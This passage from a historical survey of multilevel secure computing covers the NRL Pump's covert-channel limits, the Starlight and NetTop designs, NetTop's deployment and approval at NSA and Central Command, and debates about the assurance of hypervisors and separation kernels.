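because the last delay took either one millisecond or two. This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel's capacity is the base-two logarithm of that factor, about 0.69 bits per millisecond. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would leak in about 23 seconds.

A buffer between the two computers helps only until it is full. It can acknowledge each message once the message is stored, without waiting for the high computer. But a Trojan horse on the high computer can stop accepting messages until the buffer fills up. Each acknowledgment must then wait until the high computer removes a message, so the Trojan horse controls the timing again. Acknowledgments at fixed intervals would remove that control, but the intervals would have to be long enough for the slowest case.

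The NRL Pump combines a buffer with random delays:

1. The low computer sends a message to the Pump, which stores it.
2. The Pump forwards stored messages to the high computer, measures how long each acknowledgment takes, and keeps a moving average of the most recent times.
3. The Pump sends its own acknowledgment to the low computer after a random delay. The average length of these delays follows the moving average.
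4. The low computer deletes its copy and sends the next message. The Pump keeps its copy until the high computer has acknowledged it.

Because the average delay follows the high computer's speed, the low computer slows down when the high one does, and the buffer seldom fills. Honest users lose almost no performance. A Trojan horse can still slow the high computer to change the average, but a single slow response has little effect on an average of many, and the random delays obscure that effect. Kang and Moskowitz chose a distribution of delays with no maximum, because a Trojan horse could send a perfectly clear signal by exceeding a maximum.

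By one estimate, the Pump reduces the worst-case leak by a factor of at least *n*, the number of messages that fit in the buffer. If an acknowledgment takes at least one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. A 2,000-character page would then take about 27 minutes to leak, which gives security staff some chance of noticing, but a 256-bit encryption key would still leak in about 26 seconds.

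The estimate also rests partly on judgment. Kang and Moskowitz considered three attack strategies. For the third, signaling through the moving average itself, they gave a bound that they believed was valid but had not fully derived. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, a comparison by another group, describes the Pump as "very hard to analyze". Froscher and colleagues kept an interim device available for the Navy project. It was less reliable than the Pump but leaked less, and they thought it might be easier to accredit.

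By 1996 NRL had two prototypes, one on a commercial high-assurance operating system and the other on a DOS PC with two network cards. It planned to use the lessons from both in a final hardware version.

### Starlight

The Pump moves data between computers but does not let a person work on two networks from one desk. Australia's defense research organization developed a device that does, called Starlight. The organization, later named DST Group, credits Mark Anderson as the principal inventor in 1992 and says it licensed the technology to Tenix in 1996. *Starlight* (Anderson, North and colleagues, 1996) describes the main product, the Interactive Link, as an add-on for commercial workstations and PCs on classified networks.

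Starlight is an access solution because it lets a user at a workstation on the high network also use programs on the low network. The keyboard and mouse plug into a trusted switch, which sends keystrokes and mouse movements to the workstation when the user selects the high network and to the low network when the user selects that instead. Screen output from programs on the low network travels up through a one-way link to the workstation, which displays it in a window beside the user's classified work.

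The workstation has no connection through which it could send data to the low network. A Trojan horse on it can read everything on the high network and in the low window but cannot type into that window, because the low network accepts input only from the switch. Security depends on the switch, the one-way link, and a keyboard and mouse that store nothing. A keyboard with memory could record a password typed on the high side and release it after the user switched to the low side.

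An earlier Australian design needed much more trusted equipment. According to the patent *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks*, it encrypted everything that passed through the user's interface, required a trusted component in the remote computer, and used special video hardware to create a trusted window. It also did not let data flow freely from the low network to the high one.

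Starlight cannot stop users from typing a secret into the wrong window. The high workstation also draws the screen, so a Trojan horse there could alter what appears in the low window and perhaps trick the user into typing something revealing. Such an attack is much slower and less reliable than copying a file. DST Group reports that Australia's defense and foreign affairs departments use Starlight, and that it is also used in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand, but does not give the number of installations.

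### The 1997 architecture

In 1997 Kang, Froscher and Moskowitz of NRL proposed, in *An Architecture for Multilevel Secure Interoperability*, building a multilevel system from commercial single-level hardware and software together with the Pump and Starlight. They showed how to build a multilevel version of CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different computers call each other, from an ordinary copy of CORBA at each level.

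The Pump brings the press article and the cable up to the analyst's Top Secret workstation, where the analyst can quote both in the report. The analyst can use Starlight to open a window on the Secret network and write the colleague's version there. The analyst can also use Starlight to correct a harmless error in a Secret record, and the Pump then carries the correction up to the Top Secret workstation.

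Neither device can send an existing Top Secret document to a lower level. In *A Strategy for an MLS Workflow Management System*, Kang, Froscher and colleagues add a downgrader to do this. The organization that owns the information decides what to release, and may first remove the name of a source or blur an image. These decisions require the same judgment as they would with a guard between any two separate networks.

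NRL's architecture therefore reduces the number of computers on the desk and the amount of data people carry by hand, but not the number of networks.

### The origin of "multiple single level"

The phrase "Multiple Single Level" is probably older than NetTop, although Meushaw and Simard wrote in 2008 that their NSA team had coined it to describe that system. The workflow paper by Kang and colleagues, from 1999, already refers to "the multiple single-level architecture" and cites earlier papers for a description of it. The NSA team took up the advisory board's challenge only after the summer of 1999 and demonstrated its prototype in July 2000. The abstract of NRL's 1997 paper contains the idea but not the exact phrase.

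The NSA team may have arrived at the phrase independently and may have coined the abbreviation MSL. NRL treated multiple single-level computers as a way to build a multilevel system and called the result MLS in its papers, whereas NSA used MSL to distinguish NetTop from an MLS system.

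## NetTop: virtual machines on one NSA-designed workstation

NetTop, short for "network on a desktop", moved the separate computers and the network that joined them into a single PC. In 1999, NSA's advisory board asked for a safe way to use commercial software and set a one-year deadline. Four senior researchers combined existing technology and demonstrated a prototype two months early.

The Pump and Starlight were hardware devices between physically separate computers. On a NetTop machine, all the levels share one processor, one memory and one disk, and only software separates them.

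### From three boxes to one laptop

The first prototype was for travelers rather than people with several computers on their desks. NSA already offered a laptop with an encrypting modem for dialing in to a secure computer, but many customers wanted to connect through an ordinary internet provider. That normally took three devices, which together were too cumbersome and expensive for travel: a workstation, an encryptor, and a filtering router that blocks unwanted traffic. The team put all three into one laptop as virtual machines, as Meushaw and Simard explain in NSA's *Tech Trend Notes* (2000).

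The team assumed that Windows might be hostile, so the design had to limit the harm that a compromised copy could do.

The bottom layer of software was the host operating system, which controlled the hardware. The laptop first ran Red Hat Linux, and the team then moved to Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a version that NSA had developed. SELinux adds mandatory rules about which files and devices each program may use. The host only ran the virtual machines. It had no user accounts or other applications, and the team configured it so that no network connection could reach it. An attacker therefore could not log in to it, send it a malicious message or trick a user into opening a file on it. The only practical way to attack it was from inside one of the virtual machines.

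VMware, a commercial hypervisor, ran on top of the host. It came out of military-funded research at Stanford University, and most customers used it to test software safely. VMware simulated network hubs as well as PCs, so the team could connect virtual machines much as they would connect real ones.

A hypervisor can also run directly on the hardware, without a host operating system. NSA had studied that approach in an earlier project called Neptune, but somebody would have had to keep updating the hypervisor as PC hardware changed. NetTop instead ran VMware on Linux, which its programmers were already updating for new hardware. The disadvantage was that NetTop's security depended on Linux as well as VMware.

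Three virtual machines ran on VMware. The first ran Windows NT and the user's programs. The second ran Linux and encrypted traffic with IPSec, a standard for protecting data on the internet. The third also ran Linux and acted as the filtering router. The team connected them in a line and used the laptop to reach a simulated secure network at NSA over the internet, by telephone modem and by cable modem.

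### Why the encryptor has its own virtual machine

On an ordinary PC, encryption software runs inside Windows. Meushaw and Simard point out that this makes it only as trustworthy as Windows itself. If the analyst opens a document with a hidden macro that takes control of Windows, the macro can get a secret out in two ways. It can attack the encryption software, for example by copying the key from memory, or it can bypass that software and send the secret unencrypted through Windows' networking software.

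In NetTop, the only virtual network connection from Windows leads to the encryptor. The macro can still take over Windows and read every file there, but the key is in another virtual machine. Everything the macro sends goes through the encryptor, so anyone who intercepts the traffic on the internet sees only encrypted data. To get readable data out, the attacker must find a flaw in how the encryptor handles network messages or break out of the Windows virtual machine.

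This arrangement does not stop every leak. If the classified network lets its users reach the internet, the macro can send files out that way. It could also signal to an observer by varying the size and timing of its messages. Rushby and Randell had tried to counter such signaling with equal-sized pieces and dummy traffic.

The damage from a successful attack depends on which part the attacker controls:

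| Part | What the attacker gains | What still protects the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A Windows virtual machine | The data in that machine | The encryptor and VMware |
| An encryptor | One level's key and unencrypted traffic | The separate encryptors for other levels |
| The router | Encrypted classified traffic and any unprotected unclassified traffic | Encryption |
| VMware | Potentially every level | The SELinux rules on what VMware may use |
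| The core of the host system | Every level | Nothing on the machine |

The team also intended separate virtual machines to make changes easier to approve. It produced versions for office networks, modems and wireless cards without changing the encryptor, and hoped that such changes would not require a lengthy new evaluation of the whole system. Slow evaluation had been one of the main complaints about multilevel products.

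### One virtual machine for each level

The second prototype added another Windows machine, connected directly to the router, so the user could browse the internet alongside the classified session. This gave the team a way to replace several computers on a desk with one.

The patent on NetTop, by Meushaw, Schneider and colleagues, *Device for and method of secure computing using virtual machines*, extends this to any number of levels. Each classified level has a Windows machine and its own encryptor, each unclassified machine connects without one, and they all share a router. A workstation with *s* classified and *u* unclassified machines therefore needs

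2*s* + *u* + 1

virtual machines. The second prototype had one of each and so needed four. An analyst who works at the Top Secret, Secret and unclassified levels would need six, but all three levels could share one network cable because the classified traffic leaves the machine encrypted.

A simpler version of NetTop is enough for a building that already has a separate network for each level. Each Windows virtual machine uses its own network card and cable, and NetTop needs no encryptors or router. This version replaces only the computers, so the agency still pays for every network behind them. The product was based on this version, which the team called a virtual KVM switch after the devices that let several computers share one keyboard, screen and mouse.

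NetTop ran at an acceptable speed on the hardware of the time. The second prototype ran its four virtual machines on a laptop with a 500 MHz processor and 384 megabytes of memory. According to Washington Technology's *Virtual vaults*, an Air Force captain tested Windows NT under NetTop and found that it ran at about 80 percent of its normal speed. A user would hardly notice the difference in a word processor. Each additional virtual machine slowed the laptop further unless the laptop had more memory.

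The host encrypted the whole disk, and starting the machine required a floppy disk and a PIN, so a thief could not simply read the files. A virtual machine could also discard all changes to its disk when it shut down, so any alteration an attacker made to the router would vanish at the next restart.

### Moving data and detecting failures

Many users also had to copy text from one level to another. VMware's shared clipboard could do this between virtual machines, but the team considered it unsafe for classified work. They designed a replacement, the Regrader, which sends every transfer through a central server.

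The server checks whether that user may make that kind of transfer. It also sends a challenge to a security token that the user holds, so that malware in Windows cannot approve a transfer by itself. The server could then remove hidden or malicious content and keep a log of transfers for security staff to check. The patent gives an example of a rule that allows data to go to a higher level but not to a lower one. The Regrader is thus a guard and, like other guards, has difficulty judging whether a text is safe to release. NSA later left it out of its product plan, which prohibited all movement of data between domains.

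In *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, Karger (2005), who had worked on VAX SVS before joining IBM, expected NetTop's main weakness to be that users could not transfer data between its windows. He predicted that they would want to do so almost at once and would be very frustrated. He also doubted that isolation alone was worth the trouble, because a second PC is cheap, whereas dividing one mainframe into several machines saves a lot of money.

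The 2000 prototype also had a "dead man's switch" in case part of NetTop failed. A small independent computer kept sending a test message to the encryptor and cut the internet connection if no reply came. The switch would detect an encryptor that had stopped working, but not one that answered the test while leaking data. Meushaw and Simard suggested more demanding tests, run from a server inside the protected network.

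They also listed unsolved problems. The software that starts a PC before the operating system loads was a known weak point, and NSA was still developing a trusted version. NetTop also lacked window labels that malware could not imitate. Without them, a program in the Secret window might draw a convincing copy of the Top Secret desktop and wait for the analyst to type into it.

### Two attempts to break it

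VMware's co-founder Edouard Bugnion said in Lemos (2001), *NSA attempting to design crack-proof computer*, that NetTop offered security comparable to that of separate computers. Fred Cohen of the University of New Haven said the plan made sense but that VMware did not yet provide the assurance it required. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, had just identified several security problems in the virtualization techniques then used on Intel's Pentium processors.

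NSA first tested isolation on a single machine. Seven of its security evaluators spent ten weeks on VMware running on a Linux host, with limited help from VMware's developers. They had full control of one virtual machine and could write any program they liked to attack the host or another virtual machine. They crashed their own virtual machine, but the host and the other virtual machines kept running. They found no flaw serious enough to stop the project. In January 2001, VMware (2001) announced a research agreement with NSA to "enhance and certify" the security of its product.

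This was a reasonable test of the main risk, because the evaluators began with full control of one level, as a successful attacker would. But it did not cover attacks over a network.

The second study began in the summer of 2001. Fifteen trainees in an NSA program for network security specialists worked for twelve weeks under one of the agency's most respected evaluators. They tested a workstation that ran two virtual machines, each on a different network, on a locked-down SELinux host. They had to find out whether an attacker on a network could do anything to the workstation that would not work against two real computers. They were eager to embarrass the designers, and some expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through."

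The host was so restricted that the trainees asked the team to relax its rules to give them a foothold. They suggested several improvements and raised issues about maintaining the system over its lifetime, but they too found no flaw that would stop the project.

The two studies make it unlikely that NetTop had an easily found flaw in 2001. They cannot rule out every flaw, since a tester who finds nothing in twelve weeks might find something with more time. Linux and VMware were too large for anyone to produce the stronger evidence that the Orange Book's higher ratings had required. In 2000 the designers had set a lower standard, which was to show that NetTop was as secure as the separate devices it replaced.

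While the trainees were still at work, NSA managers asked them whether NetTop was suitable for US Central Command. Most thought it good enough to separate adjacent levels, such as Top Secret and Secret, but had reservations about recommending it for a machine also connected to an unclassified network.

The distinction makes sense because the consequences of a failure differ so much. If the separation between Top Secret and Secret fails, the data reaches a network that has no direct internet connection and whose users all have clearances, whereas an attacker who gets through a virtual machine on an unclassified network could be anyone on the internet.

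### Deployment at Central Command

NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which develops the agency's security products, had shown little interest in NetTop. Its managers thought NetTop offered less assurance than the products they normally endorsed. In July 2001, the advisory board recommended a program office, and the directorate responded with several studies, including one of the total cost of ownership. A meeting on September 10, 2001, to decide NetTop's future ended without a decision.

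After the attacks of the next day, Central Command led the military response from Tampa, Florida. An NSA representative who visited soon afterward saw how much equipment its coalition networks required and suggested using NetTop to reduce the number of computers. The need was so urgent that the directorate named a program manager but left the research group to build and install the machines.

The Central Command version, called CenTop, could connect to six networks at once, several of which could be coalition networks at the same security level. Each virtual machine ran the command's standard Windows software. Users could have two monitors. The team redesigned the interface to look like an ordinary Windows workstation and hid most traces of Linux.

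Users liked CenTop, but the staff who maintained it were less enthusiastic. The command worked around the clock, but NetTop at first had no round-the-clock support. Central auditing and remote configuration also worked poorly. Meushaw and Simard write that most of these problems did not come from the design but still left a bad first impression. They wished they had won over the support groups and found a senior advocate at the command before they began.

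One incident did come from the design. Windows crashed in one of the virtual machines and showed its blue error screen. An experienced operator pressed the reset button, as he would have on any PC, and restarted every virtual machine on the workstation. With six separate computers, he would have lost only one session. The designers later wrote that the button should have restarted only the crashed virtual machine.

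However, no such change can remove the shared hardware, so a failed power supply or disk would still cut the user off from all six networks.

### Approval in stages

The evaluation slowed after the first rush of the war, and formal decisions about how agencies could use NetTop took more than 18 months. NSA's evaluators made a third assessment, this time of the Central Command version. The head of the Information Assurance Directorate then approved NetTop for classified work, probably in 2003, but only for separating Top Secret and Secret networks.

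This limit removed much of the benefit for an ordinary analyst, who needs unclassified email and the internet as well as both classified networks. NetTop could replace two of the three computers on the desk, but the press article would still be on a separate machine. Central Command could save more because it had so many classified networks.

NetTop did not reduce the number of clearances needed either. The designers intended it for system-high environments, where every user had a clearance for the highest network connected to the machine, partly because a person at the keyboard could attack the hardware. Someone with only a Secret clearance could not use a workstation that was also connected to a higher network, even if only the Secret window was open.

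The directorate's approval also did not bind the intelligence agencies, which had their own process under Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/3. That directive's criteria were not written for one computer running several operating systems at once. The designers had to explain NetTop to a new group of accrediting officials. Each was reluctant to decide alone, because when one agency accepts a risk on a shared network, it exposes the others too.

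By August 2007, officials had approved the commercial versions for Top Secret and lower networks at highly secure sites such as intelligence headquarters, according to Route Fifty's *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses*. They had also approved the versions for access to Secret and lower networks under limited conditions, so the 2003 restriction had loosened somewhat. Neither approval allowed transfers. Route Fifty's *NetTop technology keeps users in mind* reported that both versions were on a list of about 14 cross-domain products the US government recommended to its agencies.

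The next step was to approve NetTop for riskier places, including some near battlefields. This could increase the number of potential users. One senior executive told Route Fifty that "wars are fought by people with secret-level clearances", who far outnumber the analysts with Top Secret ones. Officials expected the approvals by the end of 2007. Each would cover only one company's version, used for a specific purpose in a specific environment.

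### Licenses, sales and other uses

NSA wanted companies to sell NetTop to businesses as well as to the government, because a large commercial market would lower the price for agencies. The team patented the design and registered the name as a trademark, which was unusual for NSA. The team had learned from the Fortezza encryption card, which the agency had to rename from Tessera because nobody had filed for the trademark.

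Negotiations with the first company, Compaq, stopped when it prepared to merge with Hewlett-Packard (HP). HP signed a license in November 2002, almost two years after the talks had started. Trusted Computer Solutions, a smaller firm with much more accreditation experience, became the second licensee about two years later. It used the technology for a thin-client product called NetTop2.

HP's sales of NetTop grew steadily but slowly. NSA was not a major customer, because a group of companies ran its office computers under a contract whose terms did not fit NetTop. By 2008 agencies used several thousand NetTop machines daily. In 2000 the designers had hoped to reach their customers within three to five years, but in 2008 they still did not consider NetTop widely used.

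The NetTop architecture had several other uses. BoxTop gave analysts a second virtual machine for opening files that might contain malware. Files came in over a one-way link, and information went out through a special printing mechanism. A button restored the virtual machine to a clean state.

ClearRealm did something similar for software that NSA needed urgently but had not had time to review. The team put the software between two virtual firewalls, which let it respond to users' queries but blocked it from reaching the network on its own. Another version, ClarifyMind, gave analysts internet access over an encrypted wireless link, so the agency did not have to run another cable to each desk.

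The most ambitious experiment, the Intelligent Infrastructure Demonstration of 2003, aimed to let an analyst create a separate coalition network within minutes, without an administrator. A virtual machine is a set of files, so a server can send one to another computer. A user chose the members of a new group, its security level and the programs it needed. The server then set up the group's network and sent invitations, and the workstation of anyone who accepted received the software for joining. The system, which remained a demonstration, would have made it easier to have many networks, although each group would still have had its own copies of the data.

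### Why adoption was slow

Meushaw and Simard blame the slow adoption mainly on culture. NSA had built its reputation on encryption devices that could resist attack for decades, and its product developers distrusted a system made of commercial parts. Its business staff were used to large government contracts and saw little value in patents, trademarks and licenses. The commercial market then failed to develop. Both licensees sold mostly to defense and intelligence agencies and earned much of their money from services, so they had little reason to lower the price.

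A plainer explanation is that officials doubted whether NetTop was secure enough. Karger objected to NSA calling it a high-assurance system. Under the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book, products receive an evaluation level from 1 to 7. Karger reserved "high assurance" for levels 6 and 7, and in 2005 nobody had yet evaluated SELinux at any level. He thought Linux was so complex that it would probably never qualify without a major rewrite.

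SELinux had reached level 4 by 2008 and met some additional requirements. Meushaw and Simard note that this matched most of the operating systems in approved cross-domain products. So NetTop was no worse than its competitors by this measure, but it fell well short of what Karger meant by high assurance.

The product developers objected that commercial parts could not provide the assurance of government-built products. The designers concede this, so it is hard to call the objection only a matter of culture. Meushaw and Simard's better argument for preferring "high impact" to "high assurance" is that the realistic alternative was an ordinary commercial PC with even less protection, and that a very secure product helps nobody if nobody uses it.

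Doubts about assurance best explain where agencies could use NetTop. The trainees' hesitation about unclassified networks, the 2003 approval and the later preference for secure buildings all fit a pattern in which officials accepted NetTop where a failure would do less harm. NSA's own contract for office computers and Central Command's lack of support staff also affected adoption, but neither had anything to do with security. The intelligence agencies also took time partly because their criteria did not fit the design.

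Accreditation requirements also cannot explain the missing commercial market, because businesses did not have to meet them. VMware grew rapidly in those years, so companies had no general objection to virtual machines. A few contractors wanted something like NetTop. Washington Technology reported in 2002 that WestCam, a Houston firm working for NASA, had independently developed a similar system and then switched to SELinux. But most companies had no classification levels to separate, so NetTop appealed to them as little as earlier multilevel products had.

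Cost and convenience may also have played a part. A rival patent application, *Method for secure access to multiple secure networks* (2005), described SELinux as neither easy nor cost-effective to support. Its inventors had a reason to criticize NetTop, but Central Command had a similar experience. An agency that could put a second PC under the desk had to weigh these difficulties against a fairly small saving.

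Central Command's plans suggest demand for a workstation with fewer restrictions. *One Box* (Staneszewski, 2008) presented the command's plan for a machine that would run Top Secret, Secret and unclassified sessions together, including the internet. It would use the INTEGRITY separation kernel instead of SELinux and VMware. Meanwhile, NSA was developing the High Assurance Platform as a successor to NetTop.

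## Whether a hypervisor can be trusted to separate levels

Central Command's plan to replace VMware and SELinux with a separation kernel reflected one side of a long argument about the security of virtual machines. In 1973 Stuart Madnick and John Donovan proposed using virtual machines for security, reasoning that a hypervisor is shorter and simpler than an ordinary operating system and so should contain fewer errors. By 2008, according to a survey cited in *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors* (Karger, 2009), 55 percent of technology professionals thought a system in a virtual machine was as safe as one on a physical server, and another 20 percent thought it was safer.

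Karger considered both groups wrong. A system on its own computer is secure if its operating system works correctly. The same system in a virtual machine also needs a correct hypervisor, so an attacker has more code to search for flaws. Madnick and Donovan had made a narrower claim, about groups of users who share one computer. A small hypervisor separates those groups better than an ordinary operating system would, because an attacker who takes over one virtual machine gets only the data that machine can reach.

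Both arguments are sound, but they compare the hypervisor with different alternatives. A NetTop workstation replaced separate PCs, so for its buyers the hypervisor was an added risk.

### What users need besides isolation

In his 2005 report on hypervisors, Karger distinguishes between hypervisors that only isolate virtual machines and those that also allow controlled data sharing between them. His example of pure isolation is PR/SM, which divides an IBM mainframe into partitions. PR/SM reached level 5 of the Common Criteria partly because isolation is a simple rule to enforce. It has a few sharing features, but a customer who turns them on is no longer running the product that the evaluators approved.

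People with high clearances want to read lower-level data without copying it, and they sometimes need to release information to lower levels quickly. Karger gives the example of an analyst who learns from a spy's report that the enemy will attack at dawn. The defenders need the warning but must not learn who the spy is. The analyst has to separate the warning from the rest of the report, make sure nothing alters it during the review, and release it before dawn.

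Karger's solution to both problems is a shared file store that the hypervisor controls. A Secret virtual machine can read and write a Secret disk, while a Top Secret one can only read it. Because there is only one copy, a correction to the embassy cable appears at every level immediately. The Naval Research Laboratory's database design needed another copy for each higher level.

The same store can support downgrading. It keeps the file unchanged while people or trusted programs examine it, which may take hours, and changes the file's label only after they approve. The label change must either finish completely or not happen at all. The store can be simpler than an ordinary file system because it mostly handles whole virtual disks, which rarely change size, and small files that never change.

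The main alternative is a one-way network between virtual machines. If no information may flow from the high machine to the low one, the high machine cannot signal the low one to pause, so a trusted program between them may have to store hours or days of traffic. The NRL Pump avoided this by accepting a small leak from high to low. Karger thought a strictly one-way network would cost about as much to build as a shared file store and support fewer applications.

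Any sharing adds code that someone has to trust. Karger expected a file store inside the hypervisor to run faster than one in its own virtual machine, because each request would avoid two switches between virtual machines. He thought building the hypervisor in layers would keep the extra complexity under control. He warned against trusting such speed predictions without measurements.

Karger based his list of needs on his experience with Defense Department systems. NetTop's record only partly supports him, since some agencies found isolation alone worth buying.

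### KVM/370 and the VAX security kernel

Two earlier projects tried to build a hypervisor that both shared data and met the highest standards of assurance. From 1976 to 1982, System Development Corporation worked on KVM/370, a secure version of IBM's VM/370 hypervisor (unrelated to KVM keyboard switches). The designers wanted to keep at least half of IBM's code. They put a new security kernel underneath it and ran a separate copy of that code for each level, so a flaw in one copy would not expose the others.

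KVM/370 ran at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of ordinary VM/370 because many operations had to pass through the old code and then the kernel. It also had few management tools, and administrators could not add a user while the system was running.

Karger and Lipner thought of a similar system for DEC's VAX computers in 1981. It became the VAX security kernel, which Lipner calls VAX SVS. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that DEC chose virtual machines for compatibility. A more conventional secure system would have had to imitate VMS, DEC's main operating system, at about the cost of developing VMS itself, and then keep up with every later change to it. VMS could run on a hypervisor with only a few modifications. NSA used virtual machines in NetTop for much the same reason, but with Windows instead of VMS.

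DEC wrote its kernel from scratch, and virtual machines called it directly. The kernel ran at 30 to 90 percent of the speed of VMS. Karger and colleagues caution that this is hard to compare with KVM/370's figures, because KVM/370 had not been tuned when it was measured. DEC's kernel was still fast enough that, on a typical day, about 40 of its own engineers and managers used it to write software and documents.

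The VAX kernel labeled every virtual machine and disk, and let a virtual machine read disks at or below its own level. Pressing the BREAK key always connected the terminal to the kernel, and no program in a virtual machine could intercept it, so users could be sure they were talking to the kernel. If a user asked to delete a file, the kernel displayed the command it had received and waited for confirmation, so a Trojan horse could not secretly substitute a different file.

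Before downgrading a file, the kernel similarly showed the user the whole text, a screen at a time or on paper, and asked for approval. It refused files that contained invisible characters or lines ending in a space, because a Trojan horse could have hidden a message in them.

These protections were easier to build for text terminals than for a modern desktop with several windows, because the kernel could take over the whole terminal and did not have to control a graphics card. The kernel also had no support for fast networks, which NetTop needed.

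To earn the highest Orange Book rating, DEC had to describe the design in a formal language and prove that this description obeyed the security policy. The work uncovered several bugs. But DEC checked only informally that the code matched the description, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a successful proof would not rule out errors in the code.

| System | What separates the levels | Reading lower-level data | Assurance |
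|---|---|---|---|
| PR/SM | IBM's partitioning software | Not in the approved configuration | Common Criteria level 5 |
| KVM/370 | A new kernel under reused IBM code | Allowed | Designed for a high rating |
| VAX security kernel | A new kernel | Allowed, through read-only disks | Under evaluation for the highest Orange Book rating in 1990, later canceled |
| NetTop | VMware and SELinux | Not in the product | SELinux at Common Criteria level 4 by 2008 |

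Xen, an open-source hypervisor from the University of Cambridge, falls between these designs. It runs directly on the hardware, but it normally relies on a privileged virtual machine, often a full copy of Linux, to operate disks and network cards. IBM's sHype project added mandatory rules about which virtual machines could communicate or share resources. That brought Xen closer to the sharing that Karger wanted, but the Linux virtual machine was still a large body of code that could undermine the separation.

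Newer processors reduced part of this problem. A disk or network controller can usually read and write memory by itself, so a faulty driver could make it read or overwrite another virtual machine's data. Karger recommended hardware that limits each device to the memory assigned to it. With this hardware, most drivers no longer need to be trusted, but the driver for a disk or network card that several levels share still must be. In 2009 he still considered modern hypervisors much larger and more complex than necessary.

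### Separation kernels

John Rushby, who designed the distributed secure system with Randell, had proposed a more radical simplification in 1981, the separation kernel. It makes one processor behave like several computers joined by a few known wires. The kernel contains no rules about classification levels such as "Secret", and it has no user accounts, file system or network software.

An engineer writes a fixed plan that divides the memory into partitions, gives each one a share of processor time, and lists the channels between them. For the analyst's computer, the plan might include a channel from the Secret partition to the Top Secret one and none in the other direction. The kernel runs the Secret partition until its time is up, saves its data and clears it from the processor, and then runs the Top Secret partition. The kernel also blocks any memory access that the plan does not allow.

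Everything else goes into the partitions. One might hold an encryptor and another a guard, and evaluators can examine each without studying the whole machine again. This is the idea behind MILS, or Multiple Independent Levels of Security.

A kernel this small makes it feasible to prove the main claim, that nothing in one partition can affect another except through a listed channel. Because the kernel has a fixed plan and few operations, mathematicians can check that each operation preserves this property. Rockwell Collins built a separation kernel into the microcode (the low-level instructions that control the chip) of its AAMP7G processor. According to *Turnstile* (2007), the processor won NSA's MILS certification partly because of a formal proof. The company then used the processor to build a guard, with the checking function in a different partition from support functions such as auditing.

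The proof does not show that the guard makes good decisions. If the guard's rules let a secret through, the kernel will deliver it, and the proof will still hold.

Separation kernels suited aircraft and other embedded systems, where the computer is part of a larger machine. NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* attributes developers' interest to the size, weight and power they could save by processing several levels on one chip. Civil aviation already used similar kernels to run functions of different importance on one processor. Engineers write this software for a particular circuit board and may leave it unchanged for years, so a fixed plan causes them little trouble.

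MILS is harder to use on an office desktop. Meushaw and Simard acknowledged that it offered very strong isolation but rejected it for typical users because it could not run Windows. Vendors could add virtualization software to run Windows, as Central Command's plan for INTEGRITY required, but Windows also needs a graphics card, USB ports and many other devices. Each needs a driver, and PC makers change the hardware constantly.

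Graphics are particularly hard to separate because several levels have to appear on one screen. Giving each partition its own graphics card requires more hardware. If the partitions share a card, trusted software must divide it between them and prevent one level from reading or imitating another's window, and a proof of the kernel does not cover that software.

The NetTop team talked to several makers of high-assurance operating systems about moving its design onto their products. The talks failed because the makers worried about the effect on those products. Cost was another obstacle. Galois' *Separation Kernel* calls both the development and unit costs of applications for such kernels prohibitive. Galois, a software company, had a government research contract to lower those costs.

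### The US protection profile

In 2007 NSA published a protection profile for separation kernels, a standard set of requirements that laboratories could evaluate them against. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes the profile as the first that the US government had sanctioned for high-robustness products. The *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* presents compliant kernels as a foundation for mission-critical embedded systems.

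Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B met the profile. The *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) from NIAP, the US program that oversees product evaluations, rates it slightly above level 6. The certificate covers one version of the software on one model of circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor.

NIAP withdrew the profile later that year. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to difficulties with cost, complexity, scale and keeping assurance up to date on commodity platforms. A rating for a desktop PC would have needed constant renewal, because a change to the board can affect the separation.

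Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German company that sells a competing kernel, emphasized different points in Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). He said that NIAP considered any general profile inadequate at level 5 or above, where the customer's operating environment becomes important. He also argued that high ratings do not protect well enough against cyberattacks. Neither account mentions a break in an approved kernel. The problem was the expense of extending strong evidence about a small kernel to a whole PC and keeping that evidence valid.

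### The case for NetTop's restrictions

Meushaw and Simard argued that careful restrictions made VMware's weaknesses tolerable, though they did not claim it could match a separation kernel. No network connection could reach the host, NSA initially limited the workstation to adjacent levels, and every user was cleared for the highest network present. They reported in 2008 that NetTop had so far withstood attempts to exploit known weaknesses in VMware.

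Making the host unreachable protects it from an attacker who tries to connect to it directly, but not from a malicious document that takes over a virtual machine and attacks the hypervisor from there.

The clearance rule guards against users who might tamper with the machine or look at the wrong window. It does little against a Trojan horse, which can run whatever the user's clearance. A cleared insider who wants to steal secrets can already read them and may have easier ways to remove them than breaking a hypervisor.

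Keeping each workstation to adjacent levels limits the damage from a successful attack on that workstation, but not from an attack that passes through several. Suppose one workstation joins Top Secret and Secret networks, and another joins Secret and unclassified ones. Each follows the rule, yet together they create a path from the internet to Top Secret data. Specialists call this the cascade problem. An attacker would have to break through both machines and cross the Secret network between them, but if both run the same hypervisor, one flaw might be enough to break through both. By 2007, officials had approved versions of NetTop for both kinds of connection, under different conditions.

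### Flaws since 2018

The restrictions also depend on the processor itself to keep virtual machines apart. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, Spectre and Foreshadow, weaknesses that could expose protected data through side effects of techniques that make processors faster. On some Intel processors, Foreshadow could reveal memory belonging to the hypervisor or another virtual machine, even if the hypervisor's code had no errors.

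Manufacturers responded with updates that clear more of the processor's internal state between virtual machines. Some customers also had to stop different virtual machines from using the same processor core at once. Both measures slow the machine, and researchers keep finding variants. In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack that affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones despite the existing defenses.

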